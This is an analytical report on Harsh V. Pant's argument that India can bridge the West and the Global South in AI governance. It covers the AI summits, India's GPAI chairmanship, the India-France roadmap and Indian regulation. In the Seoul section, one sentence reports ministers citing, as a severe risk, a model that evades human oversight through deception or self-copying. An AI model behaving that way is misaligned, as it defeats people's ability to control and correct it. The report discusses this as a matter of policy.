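# Harsh V. Pant on global AI governance and India's role for the Global South

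## Harsh V. Pant, the AI summits and India's 2024 chairing of the Global Partnership on AI

Harsh V. Pant is an Indian scholar of international relations at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. In newspaper commentaries since 2025, Pant has argued that India can connect the West with the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, whose priorities for artificial intelligence differ from the West's. He also wants India to help write the international rules for AI rather than live under rules written by others. Whether India can do this depends a good deal on its record in the forums where governments discuss AI. These include a series of summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a standing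 body of governments and experts that India chaired in 2024.

Pant is Vice President – Studies and Foreign Policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), according to its staff biography, *Harsh V. Pant*. He is also honorary director of the Delhi School of Transnational Affairs at Delhi University. ORF calls him Professor of International Relations with the King's India Institute, but King's College London's own profile, *Professor Harsh V Pant*, lists him as a visiting professor. The profile is partly out of date, since it still carries an older ORF title, so it cannot quite settle the matter. "Visiting professor" is still the safer description because it comes from the university itself.

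Pant researches Asian security. His books, which include *India's Nuclear Policy* and *India and Global Governance: A Rising Power and Its Discontents*, are mostly about Indian foreign and defence policy. The second is the closest in subject to his later argument about AI. He approaches AI as a strategist would. In *The Great AI Race*, an opinion article for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Pant (2026) compared AI to nuclear technology during the Cold War and wrote much more about US-China rivalry than about how AI systems work.

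ORF has close ties to the Indian government but is not part of it. Each year it hosts the Raisina Dialogue, a large foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, with India's Ministry of External Affairs. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, by three of Pant's colleagues (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026), describes meetings that ORF itself held before the government's 2026 AI summit. NDTV published Pant's article as personal opinion, and nothing in it commits the government, but he praises Indian diplomacy while working at an institution that collaborates with the country's diplomats.

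### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government convened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. UK Government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries and the European Union had endorsed a declaration there, including China, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from a failure to keep such models in line with human intent, and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They made fairly modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ with national circumstances.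 The declaration mentions developing countries in one sentence, which welcomes policies that could help them build AI capacity.

India sent Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and information technology. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) reports that on the first day he told the summit that India looked at AI through a prism of "openness, safety, trust and accountability". India was already using the GPAI chair as a credential at another country's summit. IndiaAI (2023), the government's AI portal, reported that on the second day he spoke of India's leadership "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI and invited every country present to a GPAI summit in New Delhi that December.

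South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second meeting, the largely virtual AI Seoul Summit, on 21–22 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that ten countries, all of them rich, and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration on the first day. India joined only the ministers' statement on the second day, along with 26 other countries and the EU. The ministers went further on frontier risk than the governments at Bletchley had. They undertook to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. Sixteen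 companies also made voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they pledged not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, and none was Indian.

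*Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, criticises high-level AI events for having marginalised many developing countries' priorities. The Seoul statement partly supports this. Inclusivity was one of its three headings, alongside safety and innovation, and under it ministers promised joint research and talent development with developing countries. But the statement had six paragraphs on safety and three on inclusivity, and it set a date only for safety work. The balance later shifted, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) traced the summits' path from existential risk at Bletchley to "real-world impact" in New Delhi. In 2023 and 2024, though, India took part in these summits without any role in setting their agenda, whereas it held the chair at GPAI.

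### GPAI and the Indian chair

Pant seems not to have written about GPAI. He did not mention it in the NDTV article or in *Paris and Delhi* (2025), a commentary he wrote with his ORF colleague Shairee Malhotra, which refers to the British and Korean summits in a single clause. India's chairmanship still matters to his argument, because a bridge role for India would have to rest on that record.

GPAI is older than the summits. France and Canada announced it in 2019, and it began work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, hosted its secretariat from the start. GPAI brings officials together with AI specialists (now more than 500, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*) and tries to turn research into advice that governments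 can use, but it does not regulate anything. Expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo support pilot projects.

By late 2023 the Global Partnership on AI had 29 members. Sharma and Ramann (2023), in *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, counted "merely four" from the Global South. Those four would be Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal; Mexico would be a fifth if one counts a developing country that also belongs to the OECD. Sharma and Ramann wanted India to use the chair to press for AI systems that suit the Global South. They also warned that India had less AI infrastructure than the jurisdictions already setting norms, and that it still had to settle its own approach to regulation before it could help draft common rules.

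India ran for the chair as one of the largest economies of the Global South and won more than two thirds of the vote, according to Digital India's government page *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. A country served first as incoming chair, then as lead chair, then as outgoing chair. Kamat (2022), in *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI*, reported that India took on the role in November 2022, but Japan led GPAI in 2023 and India became lead chair only in 2024. This is why Chandrasekhar could speak as GPAI's chair at Bletchley before India's term as lead chair had begun.

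India's aims were fairly clear before the summit. *IGF 2023 Open Forum 111 GPAI a multistakeholder initiative on trustworthy AI* (2023), the programme for a session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, listed an Indian speaker to explain how GPAI could become more inclusive and its work more relevant to the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the GPAI summit in New Delhi on 12 December 2023. The members adopted a first New Delhi declaration there, and Chandrasekhar told reporters that it was meant to make AI's benefits available to all countries, "including the global south", according to *GPAI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi Declaration*.

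### The July 2024 declaration and the merger

The main event of India's year as chair was the meeting of GPAI's ministers in New Delhi on 3–4 July 2024. They issued a second New Delhi Declaration, in which they announced that GPAI would combine its efforts with the OECD's work on AI (GPAI, 2024).

The ministers named a much wider range of risks than the governments at Bletchley did. They acknowledged dangers from "particularly advanced AI systems", including malicious use, then listed disinformation, discriminatory bias, the lack of a level playing field, intellectual property, children's wellbeing, the environment, widening digital divides between and within countries, and the future of work. A government worried about biological weapons and one worried about being left behind could each find its concern in the same paragraph. Drafters often bridge differences this way, and it was easy here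 because the ministers did not rank the risks, set thresholds or require any member to act.

They reaffirmed a commitment to a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries" and called on all countries to join, whether or not they belonged to GPAI or the OECD. But admission would require consensus, so any existing member could block an applicant.

The merger brought all OECD and GPAI members into one partnership, which kept the GPAI name and is based on the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles that OECD countries adopted in 2019. A ministerial Council gives direction, a Plenary approves the work programme and decides on new members, and a Steering Group prepares proposals. The OECD's secretariat supports all three. The stated reasons for the merger were partly administrative. The concept note, OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI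 Secretariat* (2024), promised lower costs and less duplication. OECD (2024) also said that the enlarged body aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies.

India gained from the merger. It is not an OECD member, and it now had an equal place, at least on paper, in AI work that OECD members had until then controlled. Argentina, Brazil and Senegal gained the same. But the merger also had drawbacks. Seven months earlier, GPAI's members had committed to strengthening its "unique and independent identity", a phrase that ministers repeated in July, three paragraphs before they announced the merger. Any country that joins now must also first adhere to principles that the OECD wrote. This is awkward for a country that hopes to help write AI rules on behalf of the Global South, even if members can still shape the work that builds on those principles.

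The host's official report on the two days, which GPAI published with forewords by Indian ministers and officials, is more favourable. It claims as one of the meeting's outcomes that Global South countries "acknowledged and appreciated the role of India" in giving them a voice and narrowing the gap with the North, but it doesn't name any country that said so. The report also covers the Global IndiaAI Summit, a public conference that ran alongside the ministers' meeting and drew some 2,000 people in person. Six of its twelve sessions were labelled IndiaAI, after the government's domestic programme for computing power, data, skills and applications, and covered topics such as Indian-language models and finance for Indian startups. One session had the Global South in its title, and another brought GPAI members and companies together to look for ways to overcome the global AI divide.

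### Who joined afterwards

The merger made GPAI bigger at once, from 29 members to 44 countries plus the EU. Nearly all of the growth came from the OECD side. OECD names only six of the 44 countries as non-members of its own organisation: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All six had been in GPAI before. The newcomers did include Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, which entered as OECD members, so how one judges the result depends on how one counts:

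| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Total members, including the EU | 29 | 45 |
| Global South members outside the OECD | 4 | 4 |
| The same, plus Latin American OECD members | 5 | 8 |

The Global South's share of the membership fell from about 14 per cent to 9 on the narrow count and stayed at 17 or 18 per cent on the generous one. The membership did not broaden as India had intended on either count.

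India handed over the lead at a summit in Belgrade in December 2024, with Serbia and Slovakia to follow as co-chairs. According to IndiaAI, Jitin Prasada, by then the minister of state responsible, said there that India had brought the Global South's needs to the forefront of global AI discussions. His claim is defensible for the texts, since the July declaration devotes more space to digital divides and poorer countries than the Bletchley one did, but it is harder to defend for the partnership's membership.

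No more countries joined until February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the membership to 46. Malta is in the European Union. Saudi Arabia was the first Arab state to join, as Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026) reported. Some would place it in the Global South politically, but it is hardly one of the low- and middle-income countries that the ministers had in mind. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but none of them is in GPAI.

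Money probably does not explain this, because annual dues of 20,000 euros are small for a government. An applicant must also adhere to the OECD principles, show an active role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and get the agreement of every existing member. The last two conditions look harder for a small state with few AI specialists. It is also possible that few such countries wanted to join. But when GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, ministers called the merger a success and noted growing interest in membership around the world, according to the co-chairs' summary, OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). They also discussed drawing up a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership, which would give those countries some say over the advice but no vote in the body that issues it. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits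 to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reported that five months later 29 countries, including Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of a rival organisation based in Shanghai.

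## Paris 2025: India and France as partners between rich and developing countries

India had more say in the Paris summit than in the two before it. France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10–11 February 2025 with India as co-chair, and Modi gave the opening address at the leaders' session. Two weeks later, Pant and Shairee Malhotra published a commentary on Modi's visit in the Hindustan Times, an Indian daily. The Observer Research Foundation also carries it. Most of the piece concerns submarines, nuclear reactors, trade and student numbers. Only the first four of its ten paragraphs discuss AI, so its argument on the subject is compressed.

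Pant and Malhotra present Paris as a continuation of the British and Korean summits, with an emphasis on AI for the public good. They say India wants to share AI's benefits fairly among its own people and also advocates for the AI needs of the Global South. They think it can offer a model in its digital public infrastructure, the shared, state-backed systems through which Indians prove their identity and pay each other. They also cite a forecast, which they attribute to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that before the end of the decade more people will use AI every day in India than in any other country. They conclude that this makes India "central to any global framework on AI". India and France had just launched a joint AI roadmap, which Pant and Malhotra saw as an attempt to bridge the divide between North and South. They don't explain why these two countries should succeed, but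 presumably France has standing among rich countries and India among poorer ones.

Pant and Malhotra also concede that France and India have "fundamental divergences in approaches" to regulation. The EU AI Act, which they call the most comprehensive and stringent AI law so far, binds France, while India worries that too much regulation would stifle innovation. Modi and President Emmanuel Macron had been less frank in their joint statement, published by the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), which traced the roadmap to a "philosophical convergence in their approaches". Pant and Malhotra think India is nonetheless willing to adopt a framework that balances safety with innovation and protects individual rights, and that Europe offers "a useful case study".

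### The Paris statement and the two refusals

Many more countries signed the leaders' statement than had signed at the earlier summits. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. More than half of the countries are European, but seven are African, compared with three at Bletchley. Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand also signed. The first of the signatories' six priorities was to reduce digital divides. They announced a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which would help with data, computing power, training and finance, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

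This was close to what India had asked for. Modi told the session that governance meant promoting innovation as well as managing risk, and called for access to AI for all, "especially the Global South", according to PMIndia, the website of the prime minister's office. India also helped with the preparations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group on AI governance that they co-chaired, Singh for India's IT ministry and Verdier for the French foreign ministry. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, and met for seven months.

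The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit declaration. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, for Deutsche Welle, that the British government felt the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The Americans also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS.

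Pant and Malhotra's commentary mentions neither refusal, but the American one is more damaging to their argument. Some of the wording the United States objected to, especially on inclusivity, was meant to appeal to developing countries, so better drafting could not have solved the problem. India and France got China, Kenya and the whole EU to sign one text, but not the United States, which has the leading AI industry.

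The claim that Paris built on the earlier summits also needs qualifying. The Paris statement contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised more work on information integrity and transparency. Given those passages, Caroli slightly overstated the case in judging that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS also reported that some European officials saw few tangible results and were considering asking for no more summits, just as India prepared to host the next one.

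### The forecast attributed to the IMF

The forecast about daily AI use almost certainly comes from Nilekani and Bhojwani (2023) rather than the IMF. In *Unlocking India's Potential with AI*, they predicted that by the end of the decade "more Indians will use AI every day than in any other country". Pant and Malhotra use nearly identical wording and the same deadline. The article is an opinion piece in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, with a note at the end that such articles do not necessarily reflect IMF policy.

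Nandan Nilekani and Tanuj Bhojwani, who made the forecast, also had a stake in the subject. Nilekani co-founded the Indian software company Infosys and was the founding chairman of the agency behind Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. Bhojwani headed People+AI, an initiative that promotes uses of AI in India. They offered no model and no survey of AI users. They based their prediction on the claims that India needs AI, is ready for it, and will do it. As evidence they pointed to a young population of 1.4 billion, more than 790 million mobile broadband users, and a government chatbot for farmers that 500,000 people used on its first day. The forecast may well come true, since a country that large could have the most users with only moderate uptake. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) gave the fund's own estimate that AI could raise annual global growth by up to 0.8 percentage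 points, but that estimate did not concern the number of users.

Even a correct forecast would not fully support Pant and Malhotra's conclusion. A large number of users gives a government some leverage because companies want access to them, and the EU has used the size of its market this way. But this works only if the government is willing to set conditions for access, and in early 2025 India was wary of doing that.

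India's digital public infrastructure is better evidence. By late 2023 the country's payment system was handling more than 10 billion transactions a month, about 60 per cent of the world's real-time payments, according to Nilekani and Bhojwani. France was the first European country to launch it, starting at the Eiffel Tower. According to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, speakers at one of two policy roundtables that Indian and French officials held around the summit proposed treating AI itself as public infrastructure.

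The comparison has limits, though. A payment network mostly needs a common standard that every bank follows, and each extra transaction costs very little, but AI also needs expensive chips. India has tried to deal with this by subsidising access to more than 38,000 graphics processors used for AI and by opening a library of over 9,500 datasets, according to the government press office's explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (PIB, 2026). A poorer country could copy the rules for sharing such resources much more easily than it could buy the chips.

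### What came of the AI roadmap

Modi and Macron announced the roadmap in a single sentence of their joint statement. The details are in a Declaration on Artificial Intelligence that they signed during the same visit, and the two governments cited the declaration, not the roadmap, when they looked back in 2026. They promised to develop free and open AI resources for all countries and to avoid concentration of the technology, according to The Tribune's *India and France seek to ensure AI norms "reflect democratic values"*. They also promised to work together on computing capacity, open language models for their many languages, child safety online and digital public infrastructure for AI. As reported by The Tribune, these promises had no budget or deadlines.

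Readers can check progress using two later documents published by PMIndia. They are the joint statement from Macron's visit to India in February 2026 and the *India-France Innovation Roadmap 2030*, which the two governments adopted in June 2026.

| Promised in February 2025 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Places for ten Indian startups at Station F, a Paris incubator | Done in 2025, with talks on further places |
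| A joint centre for digital sciences | Launch announced in February 2026 |
| Open language models for linguistic diversity | No joint model in either document |
| Partnerships on computing capacity | No joint AI computing project in either document |
| "Concrete synergies" on child safety online | An expert group met at the New Delhi summit; the two sides again promised "concrete synergies" |

India and France added initiatives they had not listed in 2025, including a research centre for AI in healthcare that involves Sorbonne University, the Paris Brain Institute and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences. A joint call for research projects in AI and applied mathematics was still unfinished in February 2026. The June roadmap made "trusted AI" a central pillar of the partnership, but only two of the 19 agreements in its annex mention AI, one of them only in a company's name. Most of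 the 19 agreements are between universities.

This is a respectable record for sixteen months of bilateral science policy, but it has done little for the North-South divide, which Pant and Malhotra said the roadmap was meant to address. The June document's only AI offer to third countries is that the partners might share their methods for consent-based health data exchange with "interested partners, including in the Global South". India and France also run a separate development scheme for the Indo-Pacific, and have chosen joint projects under it in health, digital startups and digital public infrastructure. That scheme is closer to what Pant and Malhotra had in mind, but it is mainly about climate and development goals, and neither government has presented it as part of its AI work.

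### European law and Indian guidelines

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Companies must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other systems face few duties or none. General-purpose models have separate rules. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, including Indian exporters.

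India took another course. In July 2025 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee to draft a framework, and that November MeitY published the result, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee set out seven principles, or "sutras". One of them, "innovation over restraint", is that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", other things being equal. The committee found that existing law on data protection, consumer protection, crime and other matters could deal with many of AI's risks. It saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage, as BestMediaInfo's *MeitY’s new AI Governance guidelines set seven sutras and a six-pillar framework* reported.

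India's approach is closer to Europe's than the slogans suggest. The Indian committee also wanted obligations to rise with risk, and it recommended a risk classification suited to India, a national database of AI incidents, and compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors. The main difference is that the committee relied heavily on voluntary measures, though it acknowledged that the existing ones were not legally enforceable. It proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise that group, and proper resources for India's AI Safety Institute. According to PIB, amendments to existing laws would follow in the medium term where needed, and new laws only in the long term. In 2026, however, the government adopted binding rules for deepfakes and other AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for removing it.

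Europe, meanwhile, was softening its position. At the Paris summit, Macron said he too favoured cutting red tape, though he thought people would not trust AI without regulation, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised fewer bureaucratic hurdles. In November 2025, the same month as India's guidelines, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for most systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. India could now study the law's difficulties as well as its design, and its government, already worried about over-regulation, could cite Europe's shift in support of its own caution.

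By June 2026 India and France had agreed in the innovation roadmap to promote "risk-based approaches to AI governance", including for frontier models, "while ensuring that innovation and national development are not stifled". The wording, which suited both countries, takes its first phrase from the EU's vocabulary and its second from India's, and neither country had to change a law to sign it.

The Indian government then moved towards an AI law less than a year after the IT ministry's guidelines had left new laws to the long term. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the framework would focus on safety, security, skills and a "human-first approach", and that industry would have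 a key role in regulation. Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and that the time had come for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

Pant and Malhotra read the direction of Indian policy fairly well. They expected India to accept regulation in some balanced form, and IT minister Vaishnaw now says it needs a law. The European example may have helped, but Vaishnaw cited the growing risks. The ministry's consultation paper has yet to appear. On 6 December 2026, a month after the paper was due, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. India's main offering to other countries looking for a model of AI regulation is still a set of guidelines that Vaishnaw considers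 insufficient.

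## New Delhi 2026: Pant's case for India as a bridge and co-author of AI rules

Pant made his fullest case for India's role in two articles published on 17 February 2026, the second day of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. One appeared in The Telegraph and the other with NDTV. In the Telegraph article, *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, Pant (2026) wrote that India wanted to turn the international debate away from "abstract anxieties about safety and competitive advantage" and towards the politics of impact, meaning "who benefits, who is excluded, and who sets the rules".

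New Delhi was the first summit in the series held in the Global South. The earlier hosts were all rich democracies, and in Pant's view they had put frontier models and existential risk first, whereas India was treating AI governance as a question of development. That framing adds practical questions to the agenda, such as who can afford computing power and whether a system works in a farmer's language.

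His account of the earlier summits fits Bletchley Park better than Paris. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration and six in the Paris statement. *Reframing Impact*, an essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes the summits' shift from safety to action to impact as a dilution of the original idea. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so in New Delhi it was extending a change it had helped to make.

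### The three pillars and seven themes

The government organised the summit around three pillars, or "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working groups, or "chakras". The three sutras are separate from the seven in India's governance guidelines. Pant names the pillars correctly, but his list of chakras differs from the official one in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published nine days earlier.

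| Official working group | Subject | Nearest item in Pant's list |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and changes in work | None |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Systems that serve diverse communities | AI for social impact, in part |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability, shared safeguards | Safe and trustworthy AI |
| Science | AI in research, scientific collaboration | None |
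| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Systems that use fewer resources | None |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to the basic resources for AI | Democratising compute and data access |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Productivity and development | AI for social impact, in part |

Pant's other four items are factories and their supply chains, farming and food supplies, health, and the Global South. The government discussed farming and health, but as applications under economic development. It had no working group for the Global South, although it reported that more than 100 countries took part in the seven groups. The error matters a little for Pant's argument, because such a group would have given developing countries a place to agree on what they wanted India to say for them.

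### Small AI

Pant particularly emphasises "small AI", meaning cheap, multilingual systems that work with weak internet connections. He thinks India's promotion of it challenges the belief that innovation requires huge models and vast computing power. His examples are models that predict public-health problems, farming that can cope with a changing climate, and digitised government services. He wants AI to strengthen the state as well as companies.

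The idea has support outside India. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) describes small AI as affordable tools that run on everyday devices without major digital infrastructure. It found that high-income countries, with 17 per cent of the world's people, produced 87 per cent of notable AI models and held 77 per cent of capacity in shared commercial data centres. Low-income countries held less than 0.1 per cent of that capacity, and only 27 per cent of their people used the internet. Small AI may be the only kind these countries can run themselves. eTrade for all's *How the World Bank Group is scaling practical AI for development* cites handheld devices that help screen for tuberculosis without a constant broadband connection.

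India's government also bases its case on scarcity. The Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the government's annual review of the economy, simulates Indian data-centre operators over ten years. In the baseline, demand grows by 24 per cent a year, and operators wait first for finance and then, for most of the period, for graphics processors. When the economists raised demand growth to 32 per cent and made finance easier to get, operators got money sooner but then had to wait for processors. The Survey presents this as a stress test rather than a forecast, but it suggests that India can't end the shortage just by spending more. Small models that run on phones or ordinary computers avoid much of the wait.

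The same chapter warns that most countries may take part in AI mainly as users while a few shape its "trajectory, standards, cultural leanings, and pricing". If the builders of the largest models also set the standards, a country that concentrates on small AI gives up some of the influence Pant wants for India. He could reply that rules for using AI in clinics and benefits offices differ from rules for training frontier models, and that India knows more than most countries about the first kind.

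Pant says that India's use of AI in health, farm advice and digital governance gives "empirical grounding" to what it says abroad. Government figures partly support this. According to the Press Information Bureau, Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that helps farmers use a state payment scheme in 11 regional languages, had answered more than 9.5 million queries by February 2026. That number shows large-scale use, but not whether the farmers were better off.

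### Three million professionals

Pant says India wants to be a "co-author" of global AI standards and not only an implementer. He writes that New Delhi believes it has the weight to do this because India has over three million AI professionals and the world's third-largest startup ecosystem. The government's Press Information Bureau has made much the same case, listing a young, digitally skilled population, digital public infrastructure and startups as India's "durable strategic edge" in developing, deploying and governing AI.

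Official sources do not support Pant's figure of three million. The Ministry of Labour and Employment's written answer to parliament, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2025), cited an August 2024 report by the industry association Nasscom, which projected that India's AI workforce would grow by 15 per cent a year, from 600,000–650,000 people to more than 1.25 million by 2027. Even the 2027 projection is less than half of Pant's figure. At 15 per cent a year, a workforce takes about five years to double, so the starting figure probably dates from around 2022.

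A looser definition gives a total closer to Pant's. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) reports that the industry had trained over two million people in AI, but only 200,000 to 300,000 of them in advanced skills. IANS's *India’s AI workforce reaches 9.2 lakh* (2026) cites the staffing company Quess Corp's estimate of 920,000 AI professionals, including 257,000 in core AI roles. Pant cites no source and may have counted people who have learned to use AI tools along with those who build them.

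Even by the smaller figures, the workforce is large. India was also the second-largest contributor to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, with 19.9 per cent of the total, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India leading the world in AI talent acquisition* (2025). India's startups are a weaker argument. The government counts about 180,000 of them and says nearly 89 per cent of those launched in 2024 used AI, but the World Bank found that high-income countries had 86 per cent of the world's AI startups and 91 per cent of the venture capital.

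Engineers can help draft and test technical standards, but they give India less leverage over a government or company that doesn't want a rule at all. Pant also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called India a potential "full-stack AI leader", meaning a leader at every level from infrastructure to applications. Business Today's *Ahead of India AI Summit 2026, Sam Altman backs India* (2026) reported that Altman also said India was OpenAI's second-largest user base and that he planned more partnerships with the Indian government. His praise therefore partly reflects OpenAI's commercial interest in India.

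### Two bridges

Pant calls India a bridge in two senses. He places it between the "innovation hubs of the West" and the Southern countries that need to put AI to use, and between the entrepreneurial American model and China's, which he describes as "scale-driven" and "state-centric". He presents both roles in one sentence, but they require different things.

Western companies want users, and poorer countries want affordable models, training and money, so both could gain from a deal. To connect them, India would have to bargain for terms that other countries can use too, and offer systems that work outside India. One early sign that Indian systems can work abroad is Adalat AI, an AI tool used in Indian courtrooms that is being tested in Africa. Singh and colleagues think a shared common-law history and modest technical needs make it easy to copy there.

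Acting as a bridge between the United States and China would be much harder, because both governments would have to want an agreement and accept India as a go-between. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, contrasts the American emphasis on innovation and competition with China's state-led coordination, and finds that competing priorities have seriously impeded global rules. Singh and colleagues report that the US delegation in New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for global AI governance, an objection that even a skilled mediator could do little to overcome.

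Pant may be making the less demanding claim that India can offer a model with features of both. He describes the "third way" in these terms and compares it to India's foreign policy of "strategic autonomy without isolation", under which India works with rival powers but joins no bloc. India can do the same for AI without anyone's consent, for example by using American models while developing its own systems and continuing to talk to Beijing. But this autonomy wouldn't necessarily make India a mediator, because Washington and Beijing might not ask it to mediate.

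Pant also does not discuss whether India can speak for developing countries and still mediate. It probably can between the West and the South, as a negotiator for one side rather than a neutral broker. A trade-union negotiator openly represents the workers and still settles disputes, because the employer needs a deal and the members accept the result. India's position between the United States and China is different, because the South is not a party to their rivalry and India has its own disputes with China.

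The union comparison also shows that India lacks a mandate. Developing countries have not chosen it to represent them, and they don't all want the same things. MP-IDSA describes an African blueprint concerned with infrastructure and skills, South American principles that protect workers' rights, and a Southeast Asian strategy built on digital economic growth. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, criticises the term "Global South" for treating diverse countries as a single category. Pant words his own claim fairly carefully, writing of "amplifying voices" from Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which India could do without claiming to represent them.

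### The limits Pant admits

Pant concedes that India's computing capacity is modest compared with the leading countries' and that it depends on foreign chips. The Economic Survey puts India's share of the world's data centres at 3 per cent. It also points to export restrictions on the most advanced processors, which could hold India back even if it had the money. This dependence weakens India's claim to stand midway between the two powers, because a government that needs chips from one side's companies will hesitate to oppose that side.

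Pant also worries about algorithmic bias in a very diverse society and about how India will carry out its data protection law. He argues that a country that champions trustworthy AI abroad "must demonstrate regulatory coherence at home". By the time of the summit, India had selected 13 research projects on responsible AI but was still establishing its AI Safety Institute.

Finally, Pant argues that the summit's importance will depend less on communiqués than on "sustained follow-through". He thinks India was right to act early, because chances to set norms are rare, but he warns that India may raise expectations its infrastructure and finances can't meet. He sets no deadline or measure of success, but he hopes for cooperation among developing countries, innovation challenges and training across borders, which an observer could look for later.

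### The contest for power

The NDTV article describes a harsher world, in which AI is a "theatre of geopolitical contestation" and chips, data and computing power bring economic and military strength. Pant sees something like a "digital Cold War", with rival blocs trying to become self-sufficient, and says that countries that fall behind may become vulnerable. The article does not mention small AI. In the Telegraph, he welcomed India's attempt to move the conversation from "zero-sum technological supremacy to distributive justice".

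The articles are compatible up to a point, since the appeal to fairness can be sincere and still serve India's interests. Pant writes on NDTV that India cannot match American or Chinese investment. That gives it good reason to propose competing on usefulness instead of size. The Telegraph piece describes small AI as "an attempt at geopolitical positioning", which is a partial admission of this motive. Pant also says on NDTV that cooperation on standards and risks remains possible, though increasingly difficult.

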